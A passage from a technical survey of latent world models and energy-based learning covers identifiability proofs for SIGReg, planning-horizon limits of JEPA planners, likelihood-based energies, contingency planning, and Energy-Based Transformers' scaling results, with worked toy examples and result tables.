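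Adding a loss for reconstructing the image lowered the score from 96% to 86%, which supports LeCun's view that planners work better without pixel detail. The 192 numbers still contained enough information for a separately trained network to redraw the scene.

Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused the weak result on Two-Room. The agent's position there is two numbers, and the encoder has to spread them over a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But a linear probe recovered the position from LeWorldModel's representations as accurately as from PLDM's.

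### Recovering the variables of the world

Klindt and colleagues asked when LeJEPA's training would recover the true state of the world. They describe the world by variables z, such as the position and height of a cup, which nobody observes directly. An unknown process turns z into a picture, and the encoder turns the picture into a representation h(z). The variables are independent of each other and follow a standard Gaussian. A moment later, each one has the value

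z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. The encoder never sees this formula. It sees only pairs of pictures, and training makes the two representations as close as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian.

Because the Gaussian constraint fixes the variance of each component, bringing two representations closer is the same as raising their correlation. Let ρ = 0.9 and take a component equal to z. If z is 2, the expected value of z′ is 1.8, which is 90% of it. Now take a quadratic component based on z² − 1. At z = 2 it equals 3. The expected value of z′² is 1.8² + 0.19 = 3.43, so the expected later value of the component is 2.43, or 81% of 3. A cubic component keeps 0.9³, or 73%, and a mixture keeps the weighted average of its parts:

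| Component, scaled to variance 1 | Correlation between views | Loss, 2 × (1 − correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Half linear, half quadratic by variance | 0.855 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Any curvature raises the loss, so at the optimum every component is a linear function of the true variables. The components must also be uncorrelated, and the only linear maps that keep a round cloud round are rotations and reflections. The encoder therefore recovers all the variables exactly, except that it may rotate or reflect the axes. For example, one component might be (position + height)/√2 and the other (position − height)/√2.

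The proof uses only the variances and covariances of the representations, which VICReg also controls. In simulations that met the assumptions, SIGReg and VICReg did equally well, and a linear formula explained more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 true variables. With 4,096 variables and batches of 256, both methods failed, but SIGReg succeeded with batches of 1,024. With a contrastive method, the formula explained only 73% of the variance at 2,048 variables, though the researchers kept one of the method's settings fixed throughout.

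Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, only the Gaussian one guarantees a linear optimum. In the others, the most predictable function of a variable always increases with it, but not linearly. They also prove a bound on the error when training stops short of the optimum, and they checked all the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard results.

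Their planning theorem concerns costs that don't change when the axes are rotated. If the representation is a rotation of the true state, a planner that minimises such a cost finds the same actions, at the same cost, as one that uses the true variables. Suppose the cup is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (3, 4). The distance between them is 5, and it stays 5 after any rotation, provided the encoder also processes the goal picture.

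### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the variables are independent and Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by training encoders on pictures of the Reacher arm, whose state is its two joint angles. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian, a linear formula explained 95% of the variance of the angles. When they used recordings of a trained agent moving the arm to its goals, the linear fit never explained more than half of the variance in the representations. At the best spacing between frames, the individual angles could still be read off with about 80% of their variance explained. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian, wrapped around, and changed at different rates. Plans made with the encoder trained on these recordings took longer paths than plans made with the encoder trained on Gaussian data,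 which were about as good as plans made with the true angles.

Klindt and colleagues conclude that world models should learn from data from something like a random walk. But LeWorldModel learned Reacher from recordings of a trained agent and Push-T from expert demonstrations, and those are the tasks on which it beat both rivals. The theorem therefore does not explain its success there, and a planner can evidently work with a representation well short of the ideal.

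Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution. This argument is less convincing as a reason to assume that the variables are independent. When a robot carries a cup, for example, the positions of the gripper and the cup change together. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent variables as an open question.

The theorem also assumes that the representation has as many components as the world has variables. In a simulated world with eight variables, an encoder with fewer components recovered that many variables well and the others poorly. One with more components recovered all eight, and the spread of its representations revealed the true number. Spare components may still cause problems for planning. They must either fail to match the Gaussian target or contain curved functions of the variables, which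 would distort the distances that the planner minimises. This could explain why LeWorldModel performed poorly on Two-Room even though it had kept the agent's position.

Distance to a goal satisfies the condition on costs, but most of LeCun's intrinsic cost does not. A cost for a low battery, for example, depends on one variable, which a rotation may spread over every component. The designers would then need labelled examples to find that variable again, although a linear probe would be enough to do it. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows exactly how actions change the state, so it does not rule out the plans Tian and colleagues found, which exploit a model's errors.

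### DSReg and the leftover rotation

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to undo the rotation. In its example, a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If one component mixes both positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. No test of the distribution can detect this mixing, because rotating the Gaussian does not change it.

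DSReg instead uses information about which parts of the observation each component affects. Suppose an observation has four values, the cup's position changes the first two by one unit each, and the knife's position does the same to the last two. A table of effects, with a row for each value and a column for each component, then has four entries of 1 and four zeros. If the components are mixed by a 45-degree rotation, all eight entries have an absolute value of about 0.71, and the sum of absolute values rises from 4 to 5.66. DSReg estimates such tables at many points by local regression and picks the rotation with the smallest sum, without retraining the encoder.

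Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest non-zero effects recovers every variable, up to sign and order, as long as no two variables affect the same set of observed values and their effects do not cancel out. On encoders trained from rendered images, DSReg did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on all six tests of tasks that involve a few variables at a time, such as editing one property of a picture. When two variables affected the same values, DSReg could separate them from the other variables but not from each other, as the theory predicts.

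That condition may be hard to meet with raw pixels. If the cup and the knife can both be anywhere in the picture, each affects every pixel at some point, and the theorem does not apply. The method might still separate them, because it adds up local effects and the two objects cover different pixels at any moment. DSReg also needs a representation that is already a linear function of the true variables, which the Reacher recordings did not produce. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

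## Tests of how far ahead these models can plan

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC both score a plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal. In the tests described so far, the goals were usually close, or a person supplied pictures of the stages in between. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far away a goal can be before this score stops separating good actions from bad ones.

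Researchers trained predictors on top of five frozen encoders: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, DINOv2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism (which learns partly by matching video with text). The tasks came from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does things like opening drawers and pressing buttons.

### The range of a distance

The researchers took a moment from an expert's successful demonstration and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random five-step sequences. The model predicted the state after each step of every sequence. The target was the state the expert reached some steps later, and a sequence's score was the smallest distance between the target and any of its five predicted states. The researchers counted a target as within range if, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's.

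The range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other three encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task, typically about 33. In 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, the range was between zero and five steps.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted better, but its range was still ten steps. Training on longer sequences of predictions helped only up to five steps. Giving the search ten times as many candidates solved none of 60 trials on three tasks where the planner had been failing.

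Alrasheed and colleagues then used the simulator as the predictor, so that every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model succeeded in 40% at 20 steps, so prediction errors explain little of the failure at that distance.

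The problem is that the planner scores plans as if every good step brought the robot closer to the target. Suppose a gripper is at 0 on a line and a block is at 3, and the goal picture shows the gripper at 2 and the block at 1. The gripper has to pass over the block to 4 and push it back. At the start, the distance to the goal is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. If the gripper moves to 2 and stops, the distance falls to 2, but the block hasn't moved. If it continues to 4, the distance rises back to 2.83. A planner that predicts only this far and scores the final state will stop at 2. A planner that scores the closest point along the way, as this one does, scores both plans 2, because the gripper passes 2 on its way to 4. The distance reaches 0 only if the prediction includes the push back to 2.

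When the model's predictions reached all the way to a target 20 steps away, the expert's sequence beat all 100 random ones. So the distance can work for far targets if the rollout, the sequence of predicted steps, is long enough to get there. The researchers tried this and other remedies with V-JEPA 2.1 on sixteen tasks, 20 episodes each:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollout, no new pictures after the first | 23% |
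| Five-step rollout, new picture after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollout, new pictures, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty-step rollout, new pictures, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five-step rollout, new pictures, sub-goals five steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning from new pictures, the usual defence against a poor model, added only seven points with the short rollout. The sub-goals helped most, but they came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode. The hierarchical planners described earlier find their own sub-goals by search, so these results support LeCun's proposed hierarchy.

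Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model to check another system's suggestions. At each step, π0, a vision-language-action policy, proposed eight action sequences, and the world model picked the one that came closest to an expert's sub-goal. Success rose from 65% to 77% over the sixteen tasks, and no task got worse. It rose from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks, but only from 2.5% to 6% on tasks with new objects or movements, because choosing among the proposals doesn't help much when all eight are bad.

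### Why accurate predictions can give bad plans

Distance also works badly when the scene looks different from the training data. *stable-worldmodel* is a software platform on which researchers can test different world models in the same way. Its creators, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, changed one feature at a time in Push-T:

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
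|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The scores without any changes are far below the 94%, 78% and 92% for Push-T on familiar data on the same platform, so this version was harder to begin with. Even so, LeWorldModel lost nearly nine-tenths of its successes when the background colour changed. DINO-WM started from a lower score, so it had less room to fall.

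Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans in four settings that were progressively less like the training data. The errors grew with each setting, but within each one the successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors. A developer who picks the model with the lowest prediction error may therefore not get the best planner.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that recalls the encoder that left out the robot arm. If pushing a cup left and pushing it right lead to almost the same representation, the predictor can be very accurate for both, but the planner has no basis for choosing between them. On this account, planning depends on whether the action can be inferred from the change in the representation.

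To measure this, Chen and colleagues froze each model and trained a small network to recover the action from the representations before and after it. On a simulated task of moving a cube, the network's error had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction error. Running the network on a trained model takes seconds, while planning trials take minutes to hours. The researchers then combined the network's error with a second measure, using a weight fitted to the same task. The combined score correctly ranked 98.8% of the pairs of models whose success rates differed by more than five points. With the same weight, it correctly ranked only 68.5% of the pairs that matched a LeWorldModel-type model with a DINO-WM model.

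They also trained new versions of LeWorldModel with an inverse-dynamics loss. Success on the cube task rose from 74% to 84% when the loss applied to real transitions, but only to 78% when it applied to predicted ones. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can encode the action in its prediction in a form that the small network learns to read but that doesn't match anything in the real transition.

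Another way to improve the distances is to straighten the path of representations through a video by penalising changes of direction between frames. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, tried ten strengths of this penalty on LeWorldModel. With the strongest, success rose from 90% to 99% on Two-Room and from 77% to 87% on the cube task, but fell from 95% to 21% on Push-T. Predicted futures move closer together as the penalty grows, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that past some point the planner can no longer distinguish them. They found no single setting that worked well on all four tasks.

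### Likelihood as an energy

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the distance with an energy that comes from the predictor's own training loss. They train the predictor, S-JEPA, to remove noise. It receives the recent frames, a sequence of actions and a noisy version of the representation that followed, and has to restore the clean version. To plan, the program adds noise to the representation of the goal and checks how well the predictor restores it under each candidate sequence of actions:

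energy(a) = Σ_τ λ_τ × average of ‖f(g_τ, τ, c, a) − g‖²

Here g is the goal, g_τ is the goal with noise of level τ, c is the recent frames, a is the candidate actions, f is the predictor and λ_τ is the weight of each noise level. The average is over random draws of the noise. If the actions could easily lead to the goal, the predictor restores the goal well and the energy is low. With suitable weights over all noise levels, the energy is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the goal given the actions. The planner uses only two noise levels, so it approximates this bound.

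The old distance is the special case at the highest noise level. There, the noisy goal contains no information, so the predictor can only return the average of the futures that the actions allow, and the energy is the squared distance from that average to the goal. Suppose the goal is at 1. Plan A leads through a door that is equally likely to be open or locked, and ends at 1 if it is open and at −1 if it is locked. Plan B always ends at 0.4.

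| Plan | Energy at the highest noise | Energy at a noise level of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, ends at 1 or −1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| B, always ends at 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The average outcome of plan A is 0, so the distance is smaller for plan B, which never reaches the goal. With less noise (a standard deviation of 0.5), the noisy goal is usually much nearer to 1 than to −1. The predictor then restores it to almost exactly 1, and plan A gets the lower energy. As the noise decreases, a plan's energy therefore changes from having one minimum near the average outcome to having one near each possible outcome. LeCun's latent variable z was also meant to allow several outcomes to have low energy.

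Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with two doors. Only one was open, and the agent couldn't see which. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of trials with the new energy and 42% with the distance. The new energy was 44 percentage points ahead when each door was equally likely to be open, 12 points ahead when one was open 90% of the time, and no better when the outcome was certain.

On three standard tasks without such uncertainty, S-JEPA did about as well as DINO-WM but was faster, because it predicts the final state in one pass instead of step by step. It finished a maze benchmark in 9 minutes, compared with 145 minutes for DINO-WM.

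In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, S-JEPA completed 46% of tasks from a goal picture, while a predictor of the same size that used the distance completed 27%. A version of S-JEPA trained to predict two seconds ahead instead of half a second completed 57% from a goal picture and 63% from a written instruction alone, which the network turns into a goal representation. Using written instructions removes V-JEPA 2's need for a photograph of the goal. When given five instructions in a row, the half-second version completed only 1.4 of them on average. After extra training on 200 recordings from a real robot arm, S-JEPA succeeded with that arm in 85 of 100 trials from a goal picture, compared with 60 for a predictor that used the distance, and in 94 from typed instructions.

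Training a predictor with likelihood does not by itself extend how far ahead it can plan. When Hu and colleagues placed the goal two seconds ahead, the likelihood-based predictor trained to predict up to half a second ahead ranked the demonstrated action no better than chance. The one trained up to two seconds ranked it ahead of 98% of the alternatives, but a distance-based predictor trained over the same two seconds did nearly as well, at 97%. This agrees with Alrasheed and colleagues' result that predictions have to extend as far ahead as the goal.

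### LeWAM: letting a policy propose the plans

The cross-entropy method starts from random actions, and random movements almost never pick up a tool or pass an object from one arm to the other. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train a policy together with the encoder and the predictor, so the search can start from plausible actions. The policy turns random numbers into a sequence of actions, so it can produce different plans for the same situation. The program draws several plans, predicts their results, and adjusts the actions by gradient descent on the distance to the goal.

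Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials and LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method in 50.9%. The difference was largest on tasks that required the robot to handle objects, such as Transport, where LeWAM scored 83% and LeWorldModel 3%. On four tasks whose goals were 100 time steps away, LeWAM scored 46% and LeWorldModel 11%. LeWAM also planned 32 times as fast.

It is less clear how much of this comes from minimising an energy. Without the search, the policy succeeded 87% of the time on four tasks, and adding the search raised success on Push-T by about 15 points. The policy learned from recordings that included expert demonstrations, so LeWAM depends on someone showing the robot roughly what to do. Fu and colleagues also train a separate model for each task. On physical robots they tested only the policy, which succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an established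 method for imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 35.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different system, also called LeWAM, that searches over the random numbers from which its policy generates actions, not over the actions themselves.

### Correcting the model during a task

A robot can also keep learning while it works, as with AdaJEPA, which LeCun helped to design. After each action, the robot compares the predicted representation with the one it observes and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. But it learns only about the actions it takes. If the model wrongly predicts that pushing the block from the left will fail, the robot never tries it, so it never corrects the mistake.

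Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, add a second term, based on an idea that Kumar and Becker proposed for control systems in 1982. It adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that the planner's candidate plans will end closer to the goal. This makes the model optimistic. The robot then tries more promising actions, and if one of them fails, the prediction error corrects the model. They call the method OpTTA and tested it on pictures with changes such as blur, darkening or shifted colours, adjusting only the predictor:

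| Model and task | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Model with straightened paths, Push-T | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 points and AdaJEPA 6.9 across these settings and three others with changed objects or physics. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the new term, making the model pessimistic, the results were worse than AdaJEPA's, so the optimism itself seems to help. They don't know why both methods made results worse on Two-Room.

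Adaptation reverses part of the drop in performance caused by unfamiliar appearances, but only if the robot can make mistakes and try again, since it may need a few failed attempts before the model improves. In these tests it could replan up to 30 times, and it could recover from any mistake.

### Outcomes that cannot be undone

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where a mistake cannot be undone. In its main example, the direct path to a goal takes 10 steps but crosses ice that breaks half the time. An agent that falls in stays there until the episode ends at step 50. The direct path therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour around the ice takes 20. LeWorldModel's planner takes the direct path because the model predicts the average of crossing and falling, and because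 a fallen agent may be close to the goal even though it can no longer reach it.

The CoLaP planner keeps LeWorldModel frozen and changes three things. A small network turns each prediction into eight possible futures. This network is trained on 5,000 recordings that LeWorldModel never saw, because LeWorldModel's errors on its own training data would be misleadingly small. A second network replaces the distance with an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, much like the critic in LeCun's design. Finally, each plan can have an alternative ending that the agent can switch to after seeing what happens.

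The estimated time has to be asymmetric because an agent can fall through the ice in one step but can never climb out. A symmetric measure would put a fallen agent at most one step further from the goal than before. CoLaP's network learns to keep successive frames no more than one step apart and to push all other pairs as far apart as it can. Because no recording shows an agent getting out, the estimated time from the hole to the goal grows large without anyone labelling the fall as a failure.

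The last column of this table gives the best result from three policies that act without any search:

| Task | LeWorldModel's planner | CoLaP | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on the direct path | 75.0% | 99.5% | 67.0% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Patch that can break the arm | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| One of two doors locked at random | 0.0% | 71.0% | 7.0% |
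| Block pushed near a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| Cube that may slip into a hole | 0.0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

CoLaP averaged 66.8% success over all nine tasks, compared with 45.4% for LeWorldModel's planner. On four of the navigation and reaching tasks, CoLaP averaged 91.4%. That fell to 70.1% without the sampled futures and to 63.4% when the distance replaced the estimated time, but only to 88.9% without the alternative endings. The alternative endings helped more on a task where a switch shows which door is locked, raising success from 59% to 87% with a perfect simulator.

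The training uses some information that a real robot might not have. Moments when an accident could happen are rare in the recordings, so Chowdhury and colleagues found them using the simulator's record of positions, then repeated them until they made up half of the training examples. The recordings must also contain accidents, which are expensive to collect with real equipment.

CoLaP's failures in handling objects come from weaknesses it does not fix. In the pit task, the safe route first takes the pusher away from the goal, and the planner looks only five steps ahead, each a block of five actions. In the cube task, the robot arm fills most of the picture and LeWorldModel's representation hardly changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and moves the arm to its position in the goal picture.

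## Energy-Based Transformers: revising predictions of text and images

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses search to revise predictions of text, video and images, whereas a robot planning with a world model searches over its actions. The Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that assigns an energy to a context paired with a candidate for what comes next, such as "the quick brown" and a guess at the fourth word. The program starts from a random guess and revises it in steps that lower the energy.

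### Training through the search

For text, a guess is a list of 50,277 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which a formula turns into probabilities. Training on one example works as follows:

1. The program draws a random guess ŷ.
2. The transformer computes the energy E(x, ŷ) of the context x and the guess.
3. The program computes the slope of the energy with respect to the guess and moves the guess against it, from ŷ to ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ), where α is the step size.
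4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made two or three moves.
5. It measures how far the last guess is from the real next token, and changes the network's weights to reduce this error.

The last step requires the gradient of a gradient. Suppose the energy is (y − w)², where y is the guess and w is the only weight. The right answer is 2, and the search starts at 0 and makes one move with a step size of 0.25. The slope at 0 is −2w, so the guess moves to 0.5w. With w = 1 it lands on 0.5, which is too low. Correcting w requires the rate at which the slope changes with w. The slope falls by 2 for each unit increase in w, so raising w by 1 raises the guess by 0.5.

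In a real network, a table of all these second-order effects would be far too large to store. Backpropagation needs only the product of the table with one list of numbers, and computing that product takes about as much work as another backward pass. An EBT also processes twice as many positions as an ordinary transformer, because every place in the text needs one slot for the real token and one for the guess. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that each move takes 3.33 times as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with two moves takes 6.66 times as much.

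The toy energy also shows how this training can go wrong. Training would settle on w = 4, because a single move then lands on 2. But the energy would be lowest at 4, so a second move would take the guess to 3. The model would be right only if the search stopped where it had stopped in training. Gladstone and colleagues therefore vary the step size and the number of steps at random. They also add noise to each move, so that the search explores more of the energy function, and keep a replay buffer, a store of earlier guesses from which some searches continue.

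Unlike contrastive methods, this training uses no false examples, and it does not need a regulariser such as SIGReg. If the energy were the same for every pair, its slope would be zero, the guess would stay random, and the error would be large. A JEPA can collapse because its encoder produces the targets as well as the predictions, whereas an EBT's target is the real token or picture, which the network cannot change. For video, the target is a compressed code from a frozen network that can also decode it back into a picture. However, an EBT has to predict every detail of its target, including those that LeCun wants an encoder to leave out.

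### Checking a guess and making one

After training, an EBT can run the search from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest energy, which Gladstone and colleagues call self-verification. Picking the best of several answers from a language model usually requires a separate checker, but an EBT can use the energy it computes, and can do so for every token.

"Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers" justifies the design by arguing that checking an answer is easier than generating one. For example, it is easier to check whether a path leads out of a maze than to find the path, and a network trained to check paths in small mazes may handle larger mazes better than one trained to generate paths.

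Every known method for solving sudokus of unlimited size can take exponentially longer than checking a solution. The gap is smaller for a maze, because a program that marks the squares it has visited finds the exit without searching any square twice. For predicting the next word of a text, the gap mostly disappears. Nobody can check whether "fox" is the right word after "the quick brown" in the way one can check a path through a maze. The best answer is a list of probabilities, and an ordinary transformer computes all 50,277 of them in the same pass that it uses to generate the next word.

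The argument would be stronger for whole answers, since a proof can be much easier to check than to find. But scoring whole texts is hard, as Miranda explains in *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026). To turn scores into probabilities for a text of 100 tokens, a token-by-token model adds up 50,277 numbers 100 times, about five million in all. A model that gives one energy to the whole text would have to add up a term for every possible text, and the number of possible texts has 471 digits. It can skip the sum if it only has to compare a few candidates, but it still has to find good ones among all those texts.

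The EBT for text avoids this problem by predicting one token at a time. It is therefore still autoregressive, and LeCun's argument about multiplying errors applies to it as much as to any other language model. But it addresses his complaint that a language model spends the same computation on every token, since its search can run longer on hard tokens.

### The language experiments

Gladstone and colleagues trained EBTs and ordinary transformers from scratch on web text. The ordinary models followed the design of Llama 2, a widely used language model from Meta. The researchers compared how fast the two kinds improved with more data, larger batches, more layers, wider layers, more parameters and more total computation. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

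On all six axes, the EBT's perplexity fell at a higher rate than the ordinary transformer's, by up to 35%. If doubling the data cut the ordinary transformer's perplexity by 10%, a rate 35% higher would cut the EBT's by about 13%.

For a test of generalisation, they took two models with the same training set-up and measured perplexity on held-out training text and on four benchmarks:

| Text | Ordinary transformer | EBT |
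|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BIG-bench, elementary maths | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BIG-bench, closing brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The EBT was 7% worse on the kind of text it had learned from, and 5% to 13% better on three of the four benchmarks. This is some evidence that it generalises better, but it comes from a single pair of models. Both models were far too weak to solve the problems, so the researchers reported perplexity instead of the share of correct answers. An EBT also uses more computation on each training token, and the experiment did not include an ordinary transformer trained with the same total computation, which could have been larger or seen more text.

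In the best-known result, the EBT's perplexity on the four benchmarks improved by up to 29% when it used more steps and several candidates per token after training. The ordinary transformer's did not improve, because it computes the same probabilities each time it runs on the same text. Ordinary transformers usually use extra computation for chain of thought. Gladstone and colleagues left this out because models this small do not benefit from it, and they expect it to help both kinds of model equally. The 29% is therefore an improvement in the probabilities of single tokens, and we cannot infer from it whether an EBT would reason better than a language model that writes out its working.

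The gain depends heavily on how the model was trained. Gladstone and colleagues removed each of their four training techniques in turn and measured how much extra computation improved perplexity on the bracket task:

| Training | More steps | More steps and the best of several guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All four techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
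| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without the replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Random step sizes matter most. A model trained without them gains almost nothing from searching for more steps than it took in training, much as in the toy example. Noise has a mixed effect. A model trained without it gains 17% from a single longer search, and the full method, which runs several searches and chooses between them, gains only 1.5 points more.

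Choosing the guess with the lowest energy can also make predictions worse. Early in training, choosing from ten guesses sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a bad guess with a low energy. Tian and colleagues found a similar failure in robot planners. In the EBT, the failure became rarer with more training. On the bracket task, the gain from choosing among five guesses grew from 4–8% to 10–14% during training, and Gladstone and colleagues project that it would be much larger with as much training data as Llama 3 had. But they did not see this growth on the other benchmarks.

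### How far the slopes reach

Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to be significantly better than ordinary transformers at the scale of modern language models, with 1,000 times more data and parameters than in their experiments. Their largest models had about 800 million parameters, and the experiments on data and batch size mainly used models with six million. The comparisons by parameters and computation used about five model sizes.

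The steeper slope of EBTs helps only if they can catch up with ordinary transformers at a feasible amount of computation. According to *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, EBTs needed about ten times as much computation to reach the same perplexity, and improved only 3% faster as computation grew. If both trends continued as straight lines on logarithmic axes, the EBT would catch up after about 10³⁴ times more computation. Even with a slope 35% steeper, it would take about 7,000 times more. The 3% difference may also be noise, since the lines were fitted to a few small models.

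The rate of improvement with more data is more promising. Gladstone and colleagues repeated that experiment with a larger model of 49 million parameters and a different collection of web text, and again found a rate up to 35% higher. If good training text becomes scarcer than computing power, a method that learns more from each token could be worth the extra computation.

Training was also unstable. It often diverged when step sizes were poorly chosen, and the researchers could not train with more than three steps. Rudraraju (2026) noted in the blog post *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent laboratory had published a replication of the 35% figure ten months after the paper appeared, although the machine-learning conference ICLR had selected the paper for an oral presentation.

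In October 2026, Pu, Lu and colleagues came closest to a larger test with *OpenEBFM*, training energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Their search takes a single step, which revises a hidden state (a list of numbers inside the model) instead of the prediction itself. The same transformer then uses the revised state to predict the next token. In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Gladstone and colleagues also revise a hidden state, to solve puzzles.

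Pu and colleagues compared their models with GPTs (ordinary language models) that had seen the same number of tokens. These are the average accuracies on 19 question-answering tasks, for models trained on three different text collections:

| Training text | Smallest GPT | Smallest energy-based | Largest GPT | Largest energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 33.8% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
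| DCLM | 36.1% | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| FineWeb | 36.3% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 43.9% |

The advantage grows from almost nothing to between four and five points, which supports the claim that energy-based models gain more from size. But the comparison is again at equal data. Gladstone and colleagues calculate that even one step of search more than triples the computation needed for training, and Pu and colleagues give curves at fixed computation only for their own models. They also do not compare their models with a network that runs the same layers twice without an energy function, which would separate the benefit of the energy from that of extra depth.

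Much larger Energy-Based Transformers are unlikely soon, according to the paper, because software that splits a large model across many processors does not yet compute the gradient of a gradient efficiently. Each of the paper's models therefore has to fit on a single graphics processor.

### Pictures that come out blurred

Gladstone and colleagues also trained EBTs on images. In one test, they compared how well an EBT and a diffusion transformer removed noise from small photographs. A diffusion transformer makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. Image quality, measured by signal-to-noise ratio, was 27.25 decibels for the EBT and 26.58 for the diffusion model at the noise level used in training, and 23.29 and 19.56 at twice that level. The EBT needed three passes through the network and the diffusion model 300, though each EBT pass also requires a backward pass to find the slope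 of the energy.

In video, where the models predicted the next frame, the EBT's error was higher than the ordinary transformer's at the smaller sizes but fell over 33% faster as the models grew. Gladstone and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each image model to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, to test whether the models had learned useful representations. The EBT's accuracy was much higher than the diffusion model's, at 5.3% against 0.3%, but both scores are very poor. LeJEPA reached 79% on the same kind of test, though it had trained on ImageNet itself.

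The EBT failed at making new pictures from captions; the images it produced were blurred. Hundreds of photographs in its training data had captions like "giraffe with a long neck", and the random starting guess contains no information about which one is the target. The training error is therefore lowest when every search ends near the average of those photographs.

Energy functions were meant to avoid this averaging. An energy can have low points at both y = 0.8 and y = −0.8, but training a search to end at the right answer tends to merge them into one. This problem doesn't arise with text, because the guess is a list of probabilities. If a sentence continues with "fox" half the time and "bear" half the time, averaging the two gives each word a probability of one half, which is the right prediction.

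*Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) proposes a remedy in which the model makes several guesses from different random starts, and training adjusts only the guess closest to the real example. Different starts can then specialise in different answers.

### Contrastive training on ImageNet

Contrastive training does not average in this way, because it does not train the search to reach a particular picture. Gladstone and colleagues rejected it in 2025, repeating LeCun's argument about the number of false examples it needs. But in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (October 2026), Lee, Gladstone and Du used it to train the Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM), whose largest version has 609 million parameters.

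A frozen network first compresses each photograph of 256 by 256 pixels to 4,096 numbers. The model then makes its own false examples. Starting from noise or, 99% of the time, from the stored result of an earlier search, the program takes 40 noisy steps down the energy for a class such as "strawberry". The main part of the loss is

loss = E(real) − E(false) + E(real)² + E(false)²

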